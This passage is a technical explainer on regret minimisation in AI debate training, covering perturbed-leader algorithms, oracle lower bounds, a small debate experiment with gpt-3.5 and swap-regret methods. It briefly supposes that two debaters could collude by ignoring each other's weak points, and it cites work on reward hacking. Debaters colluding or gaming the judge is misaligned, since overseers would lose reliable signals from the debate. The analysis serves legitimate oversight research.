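Hazan and Koren's algorithm tracks the leaders, meaning the arguments that had the best record at some point. Its average regret is of order $\sqrt{L/T}$, up to logarithms, where $L$ is the number of different leaders. Follow the leader, by contrast, does badly when the lead changes often, even if only two arguments ever hold it, as in the table above. If there are more than $\sqrt N$ leaders, Hazan and Koren's algorithm also tests about $\sqrt N$ arguments chosen at random, one of which is very likely to be among the last $\sqrt N$ leaders. The algorithm can rely on that argument until it loses the lead for good, after which few enough leaders remain to track.

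The bound in terms of $L$ doesn't depend on $N$. A pure oracle is therefore enough in principle if only a handful of arguments ever take the lead, but the number of rounds can be very large. With the constants in Hazan and Koren's proof, reaching a target of 0.1 with 100 leaders takes about 150 million rounds.

The lower bound uses a game in which the oracle's answers are correct but useless. Suppose $N=9$ and divide the numbers 1 to 9 into three blocks of three. One number in each block, chosen at random, is good, say 2, 4 and 9. Alice wins a round if her number and Bob's are both good and hers is at least as large as his. Bob plays 2, then 4, then 9, so Alice would win every round by always playing 9.

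After round 1, Alice asks for the best reply to 2. The numbers 2, 4 and 9 would all have won, so an oracle may return any of them. Hazan and Koren's oracle returns 2, which loses to Bob's 4 in the next round. Alice asks again, and the oracle returns 4, which loses to 9. Whatever list of Bob's moves she submits, some number on it is a correct answer, so the oracle never has to return a good number that she hasn't already seen. Her alternative is to look up payoffs one by one until she finds a good number in a later block. The full game has $\sqrt N$ blocks of $\sqrt N$ numbers, and the search takes on the order of $\sqrt N$ steps.

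A sequence of moves this malicious may seem irrelevant to two debaters who are both learning. However, Hazan and Koren proved nearly the same bound for that case, using a result about hill climbing by Aldous, which Aaronson later improved. Imagine a landscape with $N=2^d$ points, where each point is a string of $d$ bits and has a height. Two points are neighbours if they differ in one bit. The landscape has a single peak, and every other point has a higher neighbour. Each player names a point, and the higher point wins. (If both name the peak, the payoff depends on whether its height is even or odd, so nobody can know the value of the game without finding the peak.)

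The best reply to a set of points is then the highest point among them and their neighbours. Each call to the oracle takes the players one step uphill, and the climb can be extremely long. For some landscapes, no algorithm, including fictitious play, can get within a quarter of the value with probability above two thirds in fewer than about $\sqrt N/\log^3 N$ steps. In a debate, this means each side keeps finding a small improvement on what the other has said, while both remain far from the best argument available.

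The original lower bound is on computation, but Chen and colleagues restate it as a bound on regret, writing that regret of order $\sqrt N$ is unavoidable with a pure oracle. This is true only of a learner who must spend very little time on each round. Such a learner takes about $\sqrt N$ rounds to do $\sqrt N$ steps of work, and if average regret is still a half by then, total regret is of order $\sqrt N$. A learner with unlimited time per round can run Hedge and keep regret to $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, with or without an oracle.

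The problem is hard because Bob can choose his moves. If he drew each one independently from a fixed distribution, Alice could collect a sample whose size grows with $\log N$, call the pure oracle once and play its answer from then on. Hazan and Koren point out that an optimisation oracle is therefore exponentially more valuable for learning from random examples than for learning against an opponent. A debater trained on a fixed set of human arguments is in roughly the easy situation, but one trained against another learner is not.

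### Follow the perturbed leader

With a smooth oracle, a very short algorithm is enough. In each round, Alice does the following:

1. She gives the oracle the list of Bob's moves so far.
2. The oracle draws a random bonus for every argument and adds it to that argument's total.
3. Alice makes the argument that now has the highest total.
4. She adds Bob's new move to the list.

Hannan proposed the idea behind this algorithm, called follow the perturbed leader, in 1957, and Kalai and Vempala made it popular in 2005. In Chen and colleagues' version, the bonuses come from an exponential distribution with mean $\sqrt{T/\ln N}$. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same as for Hedge, and the algorithm calls the oracle once per round. Alice doesn't have to store a distribution, because each call returns a single argument.

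The proof starts from an imaginary player who sees Bob's current move before choosing, and always picks the argument that leads once the current round has been counted. She has no regret. Without noise, Alice's choices can differ from hers in every round, as the alternating example shows. With noise of typical size $1/\eta$, they seldom differ. One round changes each total by at most 1, so the chance that it changes which argument leads is of order $\eta$. Over $T$ rounds, these differences add regret of order $\eta T$. The noise also adds regret by sometimes promoting a bad argument. This extra regret is at most about the largest of the $N$ bonuses, which is of order $(\ln N)/\eta$. The two amounts balance when $\eta$ is about $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$.

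In Chen et al.'s listing of the algorithm, the player draws the bonuses once, before the first round. That is enough against an opponent who has fixed all his moves in advance. But an opponent who reacts could infer the bonuses from Alice's early arguments and predict her later ones. In a debate she should draw new bonuses every round, so that her past choices give Bob no extra information about her next one. Hazan and Koren adapt their algorithm in the same way before applying it to games.

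Hedge and follow the perturbed leader look unrelated, but with the right noise they are the same algorithm. A Gumbel random variable is $G=-\ln(-\ln V)$, where $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the bonus for argument $i$ is $G_i/\eta$, with a separate draw for each argument. Then

$$\Pr\Big[i=\arg\max_k\big(U(k)+G_k/\eta\big)\Big]=\frac{e^{\eta U(i)}}{\sum_k e^{\eta U(k)}},$$

which is exactly the probability that Hedge gives to argument $i$. To see why, let $E_i=e^{-G_i}$, which has an exponential distribution with rate 1. The argument with the highest $\eta U(i)+G_i$ is the one with the lowest $e^{-\eta U(i)}E_i$. That quantity is exponential with rate $e^{\eta U(i)}$, like the waiting time for a bell that rings at that rate. When several such bells are running, the chance that a given one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

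In the fifth round of the vacation game, for example, Hedge with $\eta=\ln2$ played price with probability 1/5. If Gumbel noise divided by $\ln 2$ is added to the totals of 3, 2 and 3, price also has the highest total with probability 1/5. Hedge's bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ therefore also holds here.

On the alternating example, noise removes nearly all of the regret. With $\eta=0.1$, a lead of half a point raises the probability of playing the leader only from 50% to 51.2%. Alice therefore wins each round after the first with probability 0.4875, and she expects to earn 49 over 101 rounds. Her regret is 1.5, compared with at least 50 under follow the leader.

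### Why noise is expensive

The two theorems imply that someone with a pure oracle cannot, in general, simulate a smooth one efficiently by adding the noise themselves. Suppose Alice could simulate one call to a smooth oracle in $C$ steps, using a pure oracle and payoff lookups. Follow the perturbed leader brings average regret below a half in a number of rounds of order $\ln N$, so she would reach that level in about $C\ln N$ steps. By Hazan and Koren's lower bound, this must be at least of order $\sqrt N$, so $C$ is at least of order $\sqrt N/\ln N$, or roughly $10^{147}$ steps for 1,000-bit arguments.

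In the game with good numbers, the noise helps Alice discover good numbers that Bob hasn't played yet. After Bob plays 2, the numbers 2, 4 and 9 have equally good records. A pure oracle can return 2 every time, but a smooth oracle breaks the tie at random, so it returns 4 or 9 two times in three, as long as the noise doesn't promote a bad number. Finding good numbers was the slow part, and the theorem for the smooth oracle leaves out the time it takes by counting each call as one step.

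Independent noise is also hard for an optimiser to handle. With $T=35{,}000$ and $N=2^{1000}$, the average bonus is about 7 wins, but the largest is about 4,900 and belongs to some arbitrary string of bits. An oracle that follows the definition has to take that string into account, but because the bonuses have no pattern, it could find the string only by checking every bonus.

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan avoid this problem in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018) by adding structure to the noise. They treat each action as a point $x$ with $d$ coordinates, draw one random number $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate, and give the action a bonus of $\sum_j\sigma_jx_j$. If passport, price and heat are coded as 01, 10 and 11, draws of 1.2 and 0.5 give them bonuses of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.7. Arguments of 1,000 bits then need 1,000 random numbers instead of $2^{1000}$, and similar strings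 receive similar bonuses. A follow-up, *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019), draws the $\sigma_j$ from an exponential distribution and obtains regret that grows as $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate, with a factor polynomial in $d$.

These results require payoffs to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in $x$ never changes the payoff by much. That condition alone doesn't avoid the lower bound, because Hazan and Koren showed how to extend any table with $2^d$ actions to a Lipschitz function on a $d$-dimensional cube, and proved that a learner with a pure oracle still needs time of order $2^{d/2}$ divided by a polynomial in $d$. The exponential improvement comes from letting the oracle optimise the payoffs plus a random linear term.

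*Follow the Perturbed Leader* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2020) shows that when both players learn, $T$ calls to an oracle of this kind solve a game with smooth payoffs to within an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. Many of the calls can run in parallel. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 calls, which the players can make in 100 successive batches of 100.

Structured noise fits debate best if an action is a setting of a neural network's parameters. The random term then adds only a constant to each component of the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. Agarwal and his co-authors had a similar application in mind, generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. However, their oracle has to find the best parameters overall, and gradient training isn't guaranteed to find them. The factor of $d$ is also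 a problem. Even if regret were as low as $d\sqrt T$, a network with a billion parameters would need $10^{18}$ rounds to bring the bound on its average regret down to 1.

### Is a language model an oracle?

The theory assumes a best-reply oracle is available, so its relevance to debate depends on how closely a language model resembles one. A language model falls short in at least three ways.

An oracle's input is the whole history of the opponent's play, while a model with fixed weights receives only the current transcript. The model has no information about the previous 10,000 debates unless somebody puts them in its prompt or trains it on them. Training on past debates is probably the closest practical equivalent of calling the oracle, but then each step of the theoretical algorithm requires a whole training run.

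A second gap is accuracy, because a model's replies are at best approximately optimal. One approximation that takes little compute is to sample several replies and keep the one with the best score, as *debate with self play best of n optimization* does for a proposer and a critic. *Online Non-Convex Learning* allows for an oracle that makes errors, but it measures them in the total payoff over all past rounds. An error of 0.05 wins in that total adds about 0.05 to average regret. To keep the error that small after 10,000 debates, the oracle would have to find a reply whose win rate against Bob's record is within five parts in a million of the best.

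A weaker requirement isn't enough in the worst case. Suppose an oracle is only accurate to within one percentage point of the win rate. In the alternating example, the two totals differ by half a point, which is one percent of 50 rounds, so from round 50 onward both arguments fall within the oracle's margin of error. The oracle may then return the argument that is about to fail in every round. Adding noise doesn't help once this margin, which grows with the number of rounds, is larger than the noise. There is no reason to expect a real model's mistakes to line up with Bob's next move unless Bob can predict them. However, Bob trains against this model, and his training rewards him for finding its predictable mistakes.

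The third gap is that the theorem needs the noise to be applied to whole arguments, whereas a language model's sampling applies it to tokens (words or parts of words). Hazan suggested in his talk putting the noise in the judge's probabilities or in the debater's logits, the scores from which a language model calculates the probability of each next token. The Gumbel identity holds for tokens too, so adding Gumbel noise to the logits and picking the token with the highest total is the same as ordinary sampling. The temperature is the scale of that noise, and at temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. A model that samples its replies is therefore already following a perturbed leader each time it chooses a token.

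For example, suppose a model opens its reply with "Your" (probability 0.6) or "Heat" (0.4). "Your" leads to four equally likely wordings of the passport objection, each with an overall probability of 0.15. "Heat" leads to only one argument, with probability 0.4. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them.

| | Passport objection (four wordings) | Heat objection |
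|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 69% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole arguments | 36% | 64% |

Lowering the temperature for each token favours the passport because "Your" is the likelier opening. Applying the lower temperature to whole arguments instead favours the heat, which is the likeliest single argument. Greedy decoding starts with "Your" and produces an argument with a probability of only 0.15, so it misses the most likely one.

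Sampling whole arguments correctly from a language model still wouldn't implement Hedge. Hedge makes an argument's log-probability proportional to its past payoff, up to a constant. A language model's log-probabilities initially reflect what people tend to write, and an argument can be likely without being good. Training would have to make these log-probabilities depend on past payoff as Hedge's do.

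### The experiment of Chen and colleagues

Chen, Chen, Foster and Hazan ran a small experiment on noise between December 2023 and January 2024. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model now long out of date, for both debaters and the judge. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long passages. The model did poorly on the harder questions, so they took a random sample of 100 from the easy part.

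In each debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A debate lasted up to five rounds, and each turn was limited to 500 characters. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue or to vote. The judge always used greedy decoding. The four arms of the experiment differed in what happened to the debaters:

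- In the control arm, the debaters used greedy decoding and saw the judge's true probabilities.
- In the reward noise arm, each debater saw the judge's probabilities after the addition of a separate random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- In the sampling arm, the debaters chose their words at a temperature of 0.8.
- The combined arm used both kinds of noise.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy arms than in the control arm, and most often in the combined arm, where the improvement over the control had a one-tailed p-value of 0.045. The judge also gave an answer more often (p = 0.035). With 100 debates per arm, a p-value of 0.045 corresponds to a difference of roughly 11 or 12 percentage points if accuracy was between 50% and 70%.

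This is weak evidence. With three noisy arms to compare with the control on three outcomes (correct, incorrect and no answer), there were nine possible comparisons, and Chen and colleagues report two as significant. Even if we count only the three comparisons of accuracy, the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the p-value of 0.045 is above that. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.09.

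A simpler explanation for any benefit could be that a little randomness gives the judge something new to read, which may break ties without bringing the debaters closer to equilibrium. In the control arm, the judge often gave both answers a probability close to a half, and an exact tie counted as no answer. Greedy decoding is also prone to repetition. In one published transcript from that arm, about an article on extravagant spending at a magazine company, both debaters introduce the same quotation about expense-account lunches as "another quote" in three successive rounds, and the character limit cuts them off at nearly the same point each time.

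The judge was unreliable too. In the reward noise arm's transcript for the same question, the debaters' answers were swapped. The judge voted for Debater A both times, so it gave two different answers to the same question. This is only one pair of debates, but it suggests that some of the variation between arms came from the judge or from which debater had which answer.

The experiment tested whether noise helps, not the theorem. Follow the perturbed leader needs a game that players repeat many times, basing each choice on the record so far. In the experiment, the debaters met each question once and carried nothing over to the next, and the five rounds were turns within a single debate. The noise changed one number in a prompt or the choice of individual words, rather than the totals of all possible arguments. The greedy debaters in the control arm weren't pure optimisation oracles either,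 since their replies hadn't been optimised against a history of play. Chen et al. measured how often the judge was right, whereas the theorem bounds regret, and a debater can have low regret while defending a wrong answer. Hazan said in his talk that the algorithm itself was "not yet practical".

Later experiments have trained the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used QuALITY and a judge who saw the story only through quotations, but it trained the debaters on their own debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, also uses debate to train a model, whereas Chen and colleagues used debate only to answer questions with a model that was already trained.

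## Guarding against more detailed deviations: internal and swap regret

Low external regret means that Alice would have gained little by making one argument in every round. She might still have gained a lot by replacing some of her arguments with others, as in these six rounds of the vacation game:

| Round | Bob files | Alice files | Alice receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast passports | passport | 0 |
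| 2 | sea breeze | passport | 1 |
| 3 | cheap package | price | 0 |
| 4 | sea breeze | price | 1 |
| 5 | fast passports | heat | 1 |
| 6 | cheap package | heat | 1 |

Raising any single objection in all six of these rounds would have won four of them. Alice also won four, so her external regret is zero. But the price objection would have won both rounds in which she raised the passport. Replacing passport with price would have gained her 1, and no other single replacement does better, so her internal regret is 1. The passport objection would also have won both rounds in which she raised the price. If she had swapped the two objections, she would have won all six rounds, so her swap regret is 2.

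### Regret against a set of modifications

Chen and colleagues treat these kinds of regret as cases of one definition. A modification $\phi$ is a rule that turns one mixed strategy into another. Given a set $\Phi$ of modifications, a player's regret against $\Phi$ is the most she could have gained by applying one of them in every round:

$$\text{Regret}_\Phi(T)=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t^\top\phi(x_t)-u_t^\top x_t\big],\qquad u_t=Ay_t .$$

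- External regret uses the $N$ constant modifications, each of which replaces whatever Alice plays with one fixed action.
- Internal regret uses the $N^2$ pairwise modifications. Each moves all the probability on action $i$ to action $j$ and leaves the rest alone. (The count includes replacing an action with itself.)
- Swap regret uses all $N^N$ rules that assign a replacement to every action.

For the three objections, there are 3 constant modifications, 9 pairwise modifications and 27 swap rules. Constant and pairwise modifications are also swap rules, so swap regret is at least as large as external and internal regret. It is at most $N$ times internal regret, because a swap rule makes at most $N$ pairwise replacements at once.

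### When the difference matters

Alice's swap regret of 2 does no harm in a zero-sum debate, where low external regret is enough. Her average strategy and Bob's over the six rounds are both uniform, as in the Nash equilibrium. Swapping passport and price would have helped her only because her choices happened to be correlated with Bob's.

Swap regret matters more when the judge scores the debaters separately. Suppose every statement Bob submits contains either a factual error or a fallacy, and Alice can check his facts, attack his logic or pass. In each pair of invented scores below, Alice's comes first.

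| | Bob files a slip | Bob files a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice checks the facts | 0.1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Alice attacks the logic | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Alice passes | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

Alice always picks the option with the best record so far, starting with checking the facts. Bob files slips for 100 rounds, and she keeps checking facts. Then he switches to fallacies. After ten more rounds, her record for checking facts has fallen to zero, and she starts passing. Attacking the logic would now win every round, but its record from the first 100 rounds is so bad that it doesn't catch up before round 200. Bob scores 90 points from the last 90 rounds.

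Alice's total is 0, and no fixed option would have earned more, so her external regret is zero. Her swap regret is 90, because she should have attacked the logic whenever she passed. In a long game, Hedge would fall for the same trick, since it also looks only at totals. (Deng, Schneider and Sivan devised a game of this kind in 2019.)

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, cite a series of results showing that opponents can manipulate simple learners with low external regret, but not learners with low swap regret. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, state the guarantee more exactly. Against a learner whose average swap regret vanishes, an opponent can't beat his Stackelberg payoff in the long run. That payoff is the most he could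 get by announcing a mixed strategy in advance and letting the learner reply optimally. Bob's Stackelberg payoff here is 0, whereas his trick earned him 0.45 per round. If he announces fallacies more than half the time, Alice attacks his logic, and if he announces fewer, he gains nothing when she passes. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg payoff is the value of the game, and low external regret is already enough to hold the opponent to that.

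Players with low external regret can also play badly without being manipulated. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2026) mentions games in which every player has negative external regret while always playing a strictly dominated strategy, one that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Anagnostides and colleagues add that sellers with low external regret can still keep prices at a collusive level. Two debaters might settle into a similar arrangement if both score better by ignoring each other's weak points.

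### Why internal regret alone says little

In a huge game, Alice can achieve low internal regret without learning anything. This matters for debates that aren't zero-sum, where low internal regret may look like the natural target because it leads to correlated equilibrium. If she picks uniformly at random among all $N$ arguments, moving one argument's $1/N$ probability to another changes her expected payoff by at most $1/N$ per round. With 1,000-bit arguments, submitting random strings therefore keeps her average internal regret below $10^{-300}$.

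Her swap regret can still be very large. If one argument wins every debate and all the others lose, replacing every other argument with the winner would gain her $1-1/N$ per round. Peng and Rubinstein point out that the definition of an approximate correlated equilibrium has the same weakness. If a player may replace only one recommended action, uniform play by everyone is an approximate correlated equilibrium with error $1/N$.

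Multiplying an internal-regret bound by $N$ gives a bound on swap regret, but one too weak to be useful. If average internal regret were $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, it would take about $10^{607}$ rounds to guarantee average swap regret below 0.1 with this bound.

### Controlling internal and external regret together

Chen and colleagues close the loophole by minimising both kinds of regret at once, since a debater who submits random strings has high external regret whenever a good argument exists. Their method builds on Hazan and Kale's idea of treating modifications as the actions of a second learning problem.

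Suppose that a learner holds a mixture $\alpha_t$ of modifications, and write $\phi_{\alpha_t}$ for their weighted average. Alice plays a strategy that the mixture leaves unchanged, $\phi_{\alpha_t}(x_t)=x_t$. Her payoff is then exactly what the learner's mixture earns, so

$$\sum_t\big[u_t^\top\phi(x_t)-u_t^\top x_t\big]=\sum_t\big[u_t^\top\phi(x_t)-u_t^\top\phi_{\alpha_t}(x_t)\big].$$

The left side is Alice's regret against $\phi$. The right side is the learner's external regret for not having chosen $\phi$ every time. If the learner uses Hedge, its regret is at most $\sqrt{T\ln|\Phi|/2}$, where $|\Phi|$ is the number of modifications. There are $N^2+N$ pairwise and constant modifications, so $\ln|\Phi|$ is about $2\ln N$. Controlling both kinds of regret therefore takes only about twice as many rounds as controlling external regret alone.

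To find the unchanged strategy, or fixed point, Alice has to balance the flows of probability between arguments. Suppose the mixture gives weight 2/3 to replacing passport with price and 1/3 to replacing price with passport. If Alice plays passport with probability 1/3 and price with probability 2/3, then 2/9 of the probability moves in each direction, so her strategy stays the same. With weights on all $N^2+N$ modifications, however, she would have to balance flows among $2^{1000}$ arguments.

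Chen et al. avoid this by sampling. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It calls a smooth oracle $S$ times, with new Gumbel noise each time. Each call returns the modification that would have paid best so far after the noise is added.
2. It averages the $S$ answers into a mixture.
3. It solves a linear programme for a strategy that the mixture leaves almost unchanged.
4. Alice plays this strategy, and the algorithm adds the round to the record.

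The mixture contains at most $S$ modifications, which involve at most $2S$ arguments, so the linear programme includes only these arguments. The sampling must be accurate enough that errors do not accumulate. With $S=T\ln(T/\delta)$, the sampled mixture's payoff is within $1/\sqrt T$ of the exact one in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$. By the main theorem, Theorem 5, internal and external regret are both of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ with this probability. Each round takes $S$ oracle calls and a fixed-point computation that is polynomial in $T$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$.

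For $T=35{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, $S$ is about 530,000, so the whole run takes 18 billion calls. The linear programme may have a million unknowns. The constants also matter, because the proof gives an average regret of about $6\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, which for 1,000-bit arguments is still 0.84 after 35,000 rounds. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 2.5 million rounds of 48 million calls each.

These calls are also harder to answer than those in follow the perturbed leader. The oracle needs Alice's record as well as Bob's, and it searches $N^2+N$ modifications instead of $N$ arguments. Most of these modifications replace arguments that Alice has never made, so they change nothing, but each still receives a random bonus. If one argument won every debate and all others lost, the largest of these bonuses would outweigh the winning argument's record for roughly the first 9,800 of 35,000 rounds, and Alice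 would submit random strings until then.

### From one learner per argument to one per time scale

Applying the same method to all $N^N$ swap rules would replace $2\ln N$ with $N\ln N$. Blum and Mansour's 2007 reduction needs about as many rounds but far less computation. It runs a separate external-regret learner for each action. In the vacation game, the passport, price and heat learners each output a replacement for their own objection, and Alice plays the strategy that these replacements leave unchanged. After the round, she gives each learner the payoffs, scaled by the probability that she played its objection. Each learner's external regret is then the gain from the best replacement for its objection, and these regrets sum to her swap regret.

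The total regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret per round to 0.1 takes about 330 rounds with three objections, but about $7\times10^{305}$ rounds with $2^{1000}$ arguments. Alice must also run $N$ learners, each storing $N$ probabilities.

Blum and Mansour asked whether the dependence on $N$ was necessary. In 2023, two groups (Dagan and colleagues, and Peng and Rubinstein) independently found nearly the same way to avoid it. Both groups start from the fact that a player who never changes her mixed strategy has no more swap regret than external regret. She plays all her actions against the same opponent moves, so the best replacement for one action is the best replacement for all. But a player who never changes her strategy can't learn, so both algorithms combine learners that change their strategies at different speeds.

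Dagan et al. call their algorithm TreeSwap. It needs an external-regret method whose average regret is at most $\epsilon$ after $M$ rounds, and it runs $d$ learners at a time over $T=M^d$ rounds. With $M=3$ and $d=2$, a slow learner and a fast learner run over nine rounds. The slow learner updates after rounds 3 and 6, using the average payoffs of the three rounds just played. The fast learner updates every round but restarts after rounds 3 and 6. In each round, Alice follows one of the two learners, chosen at random.

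To bound the swap regret, number the speeds from 0 (slowest) to $d-1$, and let $R_i$ be the average payoff of the learners at speed $i$. Divide the game into blocks of $M^{d-i}$ rounds, pick the best single action for each block in hindsight, and let $S_i$ be the average payoff of these actions. So $S_0$ allows one action for the whole game, and $S_d$ allows a new one every round. A learner at speed $i$ runs for one block of $M^{d-i}$ rounds, so $R_i\ge S_i-\epsilon$. It holds each strategy fixed for $M^{d-i-1}$ rounds, so no swap rule could have raised its payoff above $S_{i+1}$. Averaging over speeds gives

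$$\frac1d\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}(S_{i+1}-R_i)\ \le\ \epsilon+\frac{S_d-S_0}{d}\ \le\ \epsilon+\frac1d .$$

Suppose Bob's nine moves, in groups of three, are passports, passports, package; package, package, breeze; breeze, breeze, passports. Any single objection wins six of the nine rounds, so $S_0=2/3$. Within each group, some objection wins all three rounds, so $S_1=S_2=1$. The swap regret is therefore at most $\epsilon+1/6$. In general, the gains from reacting faster, summed over all $d$ speeds, are at most 1, so their average is at most $1/d$.

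The bound depends on $N$ only through $\epsilon$, but the number of rounds grows very quickly. With 1,000-bit arguments, Hedge reaches $\epsilon=0.1$ in $M=35{,}000$ rounds. With $d=10$, TreeSwap then guarantees an average swap regret of 0.2 after $35{,}000^{10}$ rounds, or about $3\times10^{45}$. Choosing $d=6$ and $M$ of about 312,000 lowers this to about $10^{33}$ rounds. Even a target of 0.5 takes about two trillion rounds. Peng and Rubinstein's version, which runs Hedge at every speed, has a bound of $(16\ln N/\epsilon^2)^{2/\epsilon}$ rounds for a swap regret of $\epsilon$, or about $10^{54}$ for 0.2.

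The next table compares the cost of reaching an average regret of 0.2 with 1,000-bit arguments, ignoring constants for Blum and Mansour's method.

| Method | Regret controlled | Rounds | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the perturbed leader (Gumbel noise) | external | 8,700 | 1 oracle call |
| Chen et al. | external and internal | 620,000 | 11 million oracle calls |
| TreeSwap | swap | $10^{33}$ | 1 oracle call |
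| Blum and Mansour | swap | $2\times10^{305}$ | $N^2$ probabilities |

If each learner stores Hedge's table, TreeSwap's running time grows with $N$, which is the objection Chen et al. and Buzaglo et al. raise. But TreeSwap takes at most a constant factor more computation per round than the external-regret method inside it, and a smooth oracle with Gumbel noise samples from exactly Hedge's distribution without the table. Alice can pick a speed at random, give the oracle the part of Bob's record that the learner at that speed has used so far, and file the argument it returns. The remaining obstacle is then the number of rounds.

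### Playing a distribution or playing an action

TreeSwap's guarantee applies to a learner who plays a distribution and receives its expected payoff, but a real debater makes a single argument drawn from that distribution. With so many arguments available, she may never make the same one twice. A swap rule chosen afterwards can then replace each argument with the best one for the round in which she used it, so she has swap regret for every round she lost but could have won with another argument, however good her distributions were.

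If swap regret is defined by the actions actually played, an opponent who reacts to them can force total swap regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$. Dagan et al. note that about $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds are then needed to bring the average down to $\epsilon$, so Blum and Mansour's method is close to optimal. The weaker guarantee, defined by the players' distributions, is still enough for an equilibrium. Suppose a coordinator picks a past round at random and draws new actions from both players' distributions for that round. A player who must choose a swap rule before the draw gains no more than the average swap regret of the distributions.

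### Lower bounds

No algorithm can avoid the steep growth in rounds. Peng and Rubinstein proved that when $N$ is far larger than $T$, some opponent, even one who fixes all his moves in advance, forces an average swap regret of order at least $1/\ln T$. At that rate, halving the regret means squaring the number of rounds. Dagan et al. proved a lower bound with a weaker exponent, under which the learner needs either exponentially many rounds in $\epsilon^{-1/6}$ or about $N/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Against an opponent who reacts to the learner, the first exponent rises to $\epsilon^{-1/3}$.

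A small version of their construction has four rounds and a binary tree with a root, two middle vertices and four leaves. Each vertex is an argument. In round $t$, the opponent picks the winning argument from the path between the root and leaf $t$, choosing the root with probability 1/6, the middle vertex with probability 2/6 and the leaf with probability 3/6. If Alice plays the root in rounds 1 and 2, the left middle vertex would have been twice as likely to win in each.

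Alice can undo this regret by playing the root in rounds 3 and 4 too. The left middle vertex can't win in those rounds, so over all four rounds both arguments have an expected total of 2/3. To prevent this, the opponent gives every vertex a twin. Halfway through the rounds in which a vertex is on the path, he tosses a coin to decide whether the twin replaces it. If it does, the original argument stops winning, and she can't undo the regret.

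This game has exactly one winning argument per round and a Littlestone dimension of 1. A low dimension makes external regret easy to control but doesn't do the same for swap regret. However, Dagan et al. proved that a finite dimension is enough for approximate correlated equilibria to exist, even with infinitely many actions.

Swap regret remains hard to minimise in debates where the sides take turns, even though these have more structure than an arbitrary table. *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that, to reach average swap regret $\epsilon$, a learner in a game tree of size $m$ needs a number of rounds exponential in the smaller of $m^{1/14}$ and $\epsilon^{-1/6}$. The proof, which Anagnostides and colleagues include in their 2026 paper, uses a tree with only three moves. The learner picks an opening, the opponent picks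 a reply, and the learner chooses between two answers.

This rules out fast learning, but a central computer that knew all the payoffs might still find a correlated equilibrium quickly. Whether it can do so in game trees is an open problem. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that for some two-player games whose actions are points in a $d$-dimensional cube, finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium if the answer must be highly accurate and take the form of a list of moderate length. The simplest remedy for a debate designer is to choose a zero-sum scoring rule, which removes the need to minimise swap regret.

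### Games with more structure

Several results from 2025 and 2026 assume that actions have coordinates and that payoffs depend on them in a simple way. Kontogiannis and colleagues treat an action as a choice of up to $m$ items from a list of $d$, whose payoffs add up. A debate would fit this model if an argument were a selection of points from a fixed list and the judge's score were the sum of the points' scores. The learner sees only the total score, which is a form of bandit feedback. Average swap regret is of order $\ln(d\ln T)/\ln T$, and for several standard problems the computation per round is polynomial in $d$, $m$ and $\ln T$. This avoids polynomial dependence on $N$, but the rate is slow. With 100 points to choose from, and ignoring constants, reaching an average swap regret of 0.2 requires about $10^{18}$ rounds.

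Learning is faster when the set of allowed modifications is smaller. Linear swap regret allows only modifications that are linear functions of a strategy's coordinates. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), the lowest achievable total regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ when $T$ is much larger than $d$. With 100 coordinates, reducing the average regret per round to 0.1 takes on the order of a million rounds. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) uses profile swap regret, which is also weaker than full swap regret. Anagnostides and colleagues report that efficient algorithms can minimise it, and that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent the kind of manipulation Bob used.

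Full swap regret is also manageable when the action is a single number, such as a debater's stated confidence. A debater who says 70% but is right only half the time would do better by replacing every 70% with 50%, so low swap regret here means good calibration. For convex losses such as squared error, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reduces total swap regret from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

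Whole arguments have no such coordinates, but the lower bounds also rely on many arguments each winning at some point. If only a small hidden set of arguments is ever good, Buzaglo and colleagues can bound swap regret in terms of the size of that set instead of $N$.

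## Games in which only a few arguments are any good

Nearly all of the $2^{1000}$ strings Alice could file are gibberish, and nearly all of the readable ones have nothing to do with Bali. If only a few arguments are ever worth making, and Alice can find them, the size of $N$ may hardly matter.

### Arguments that always score well

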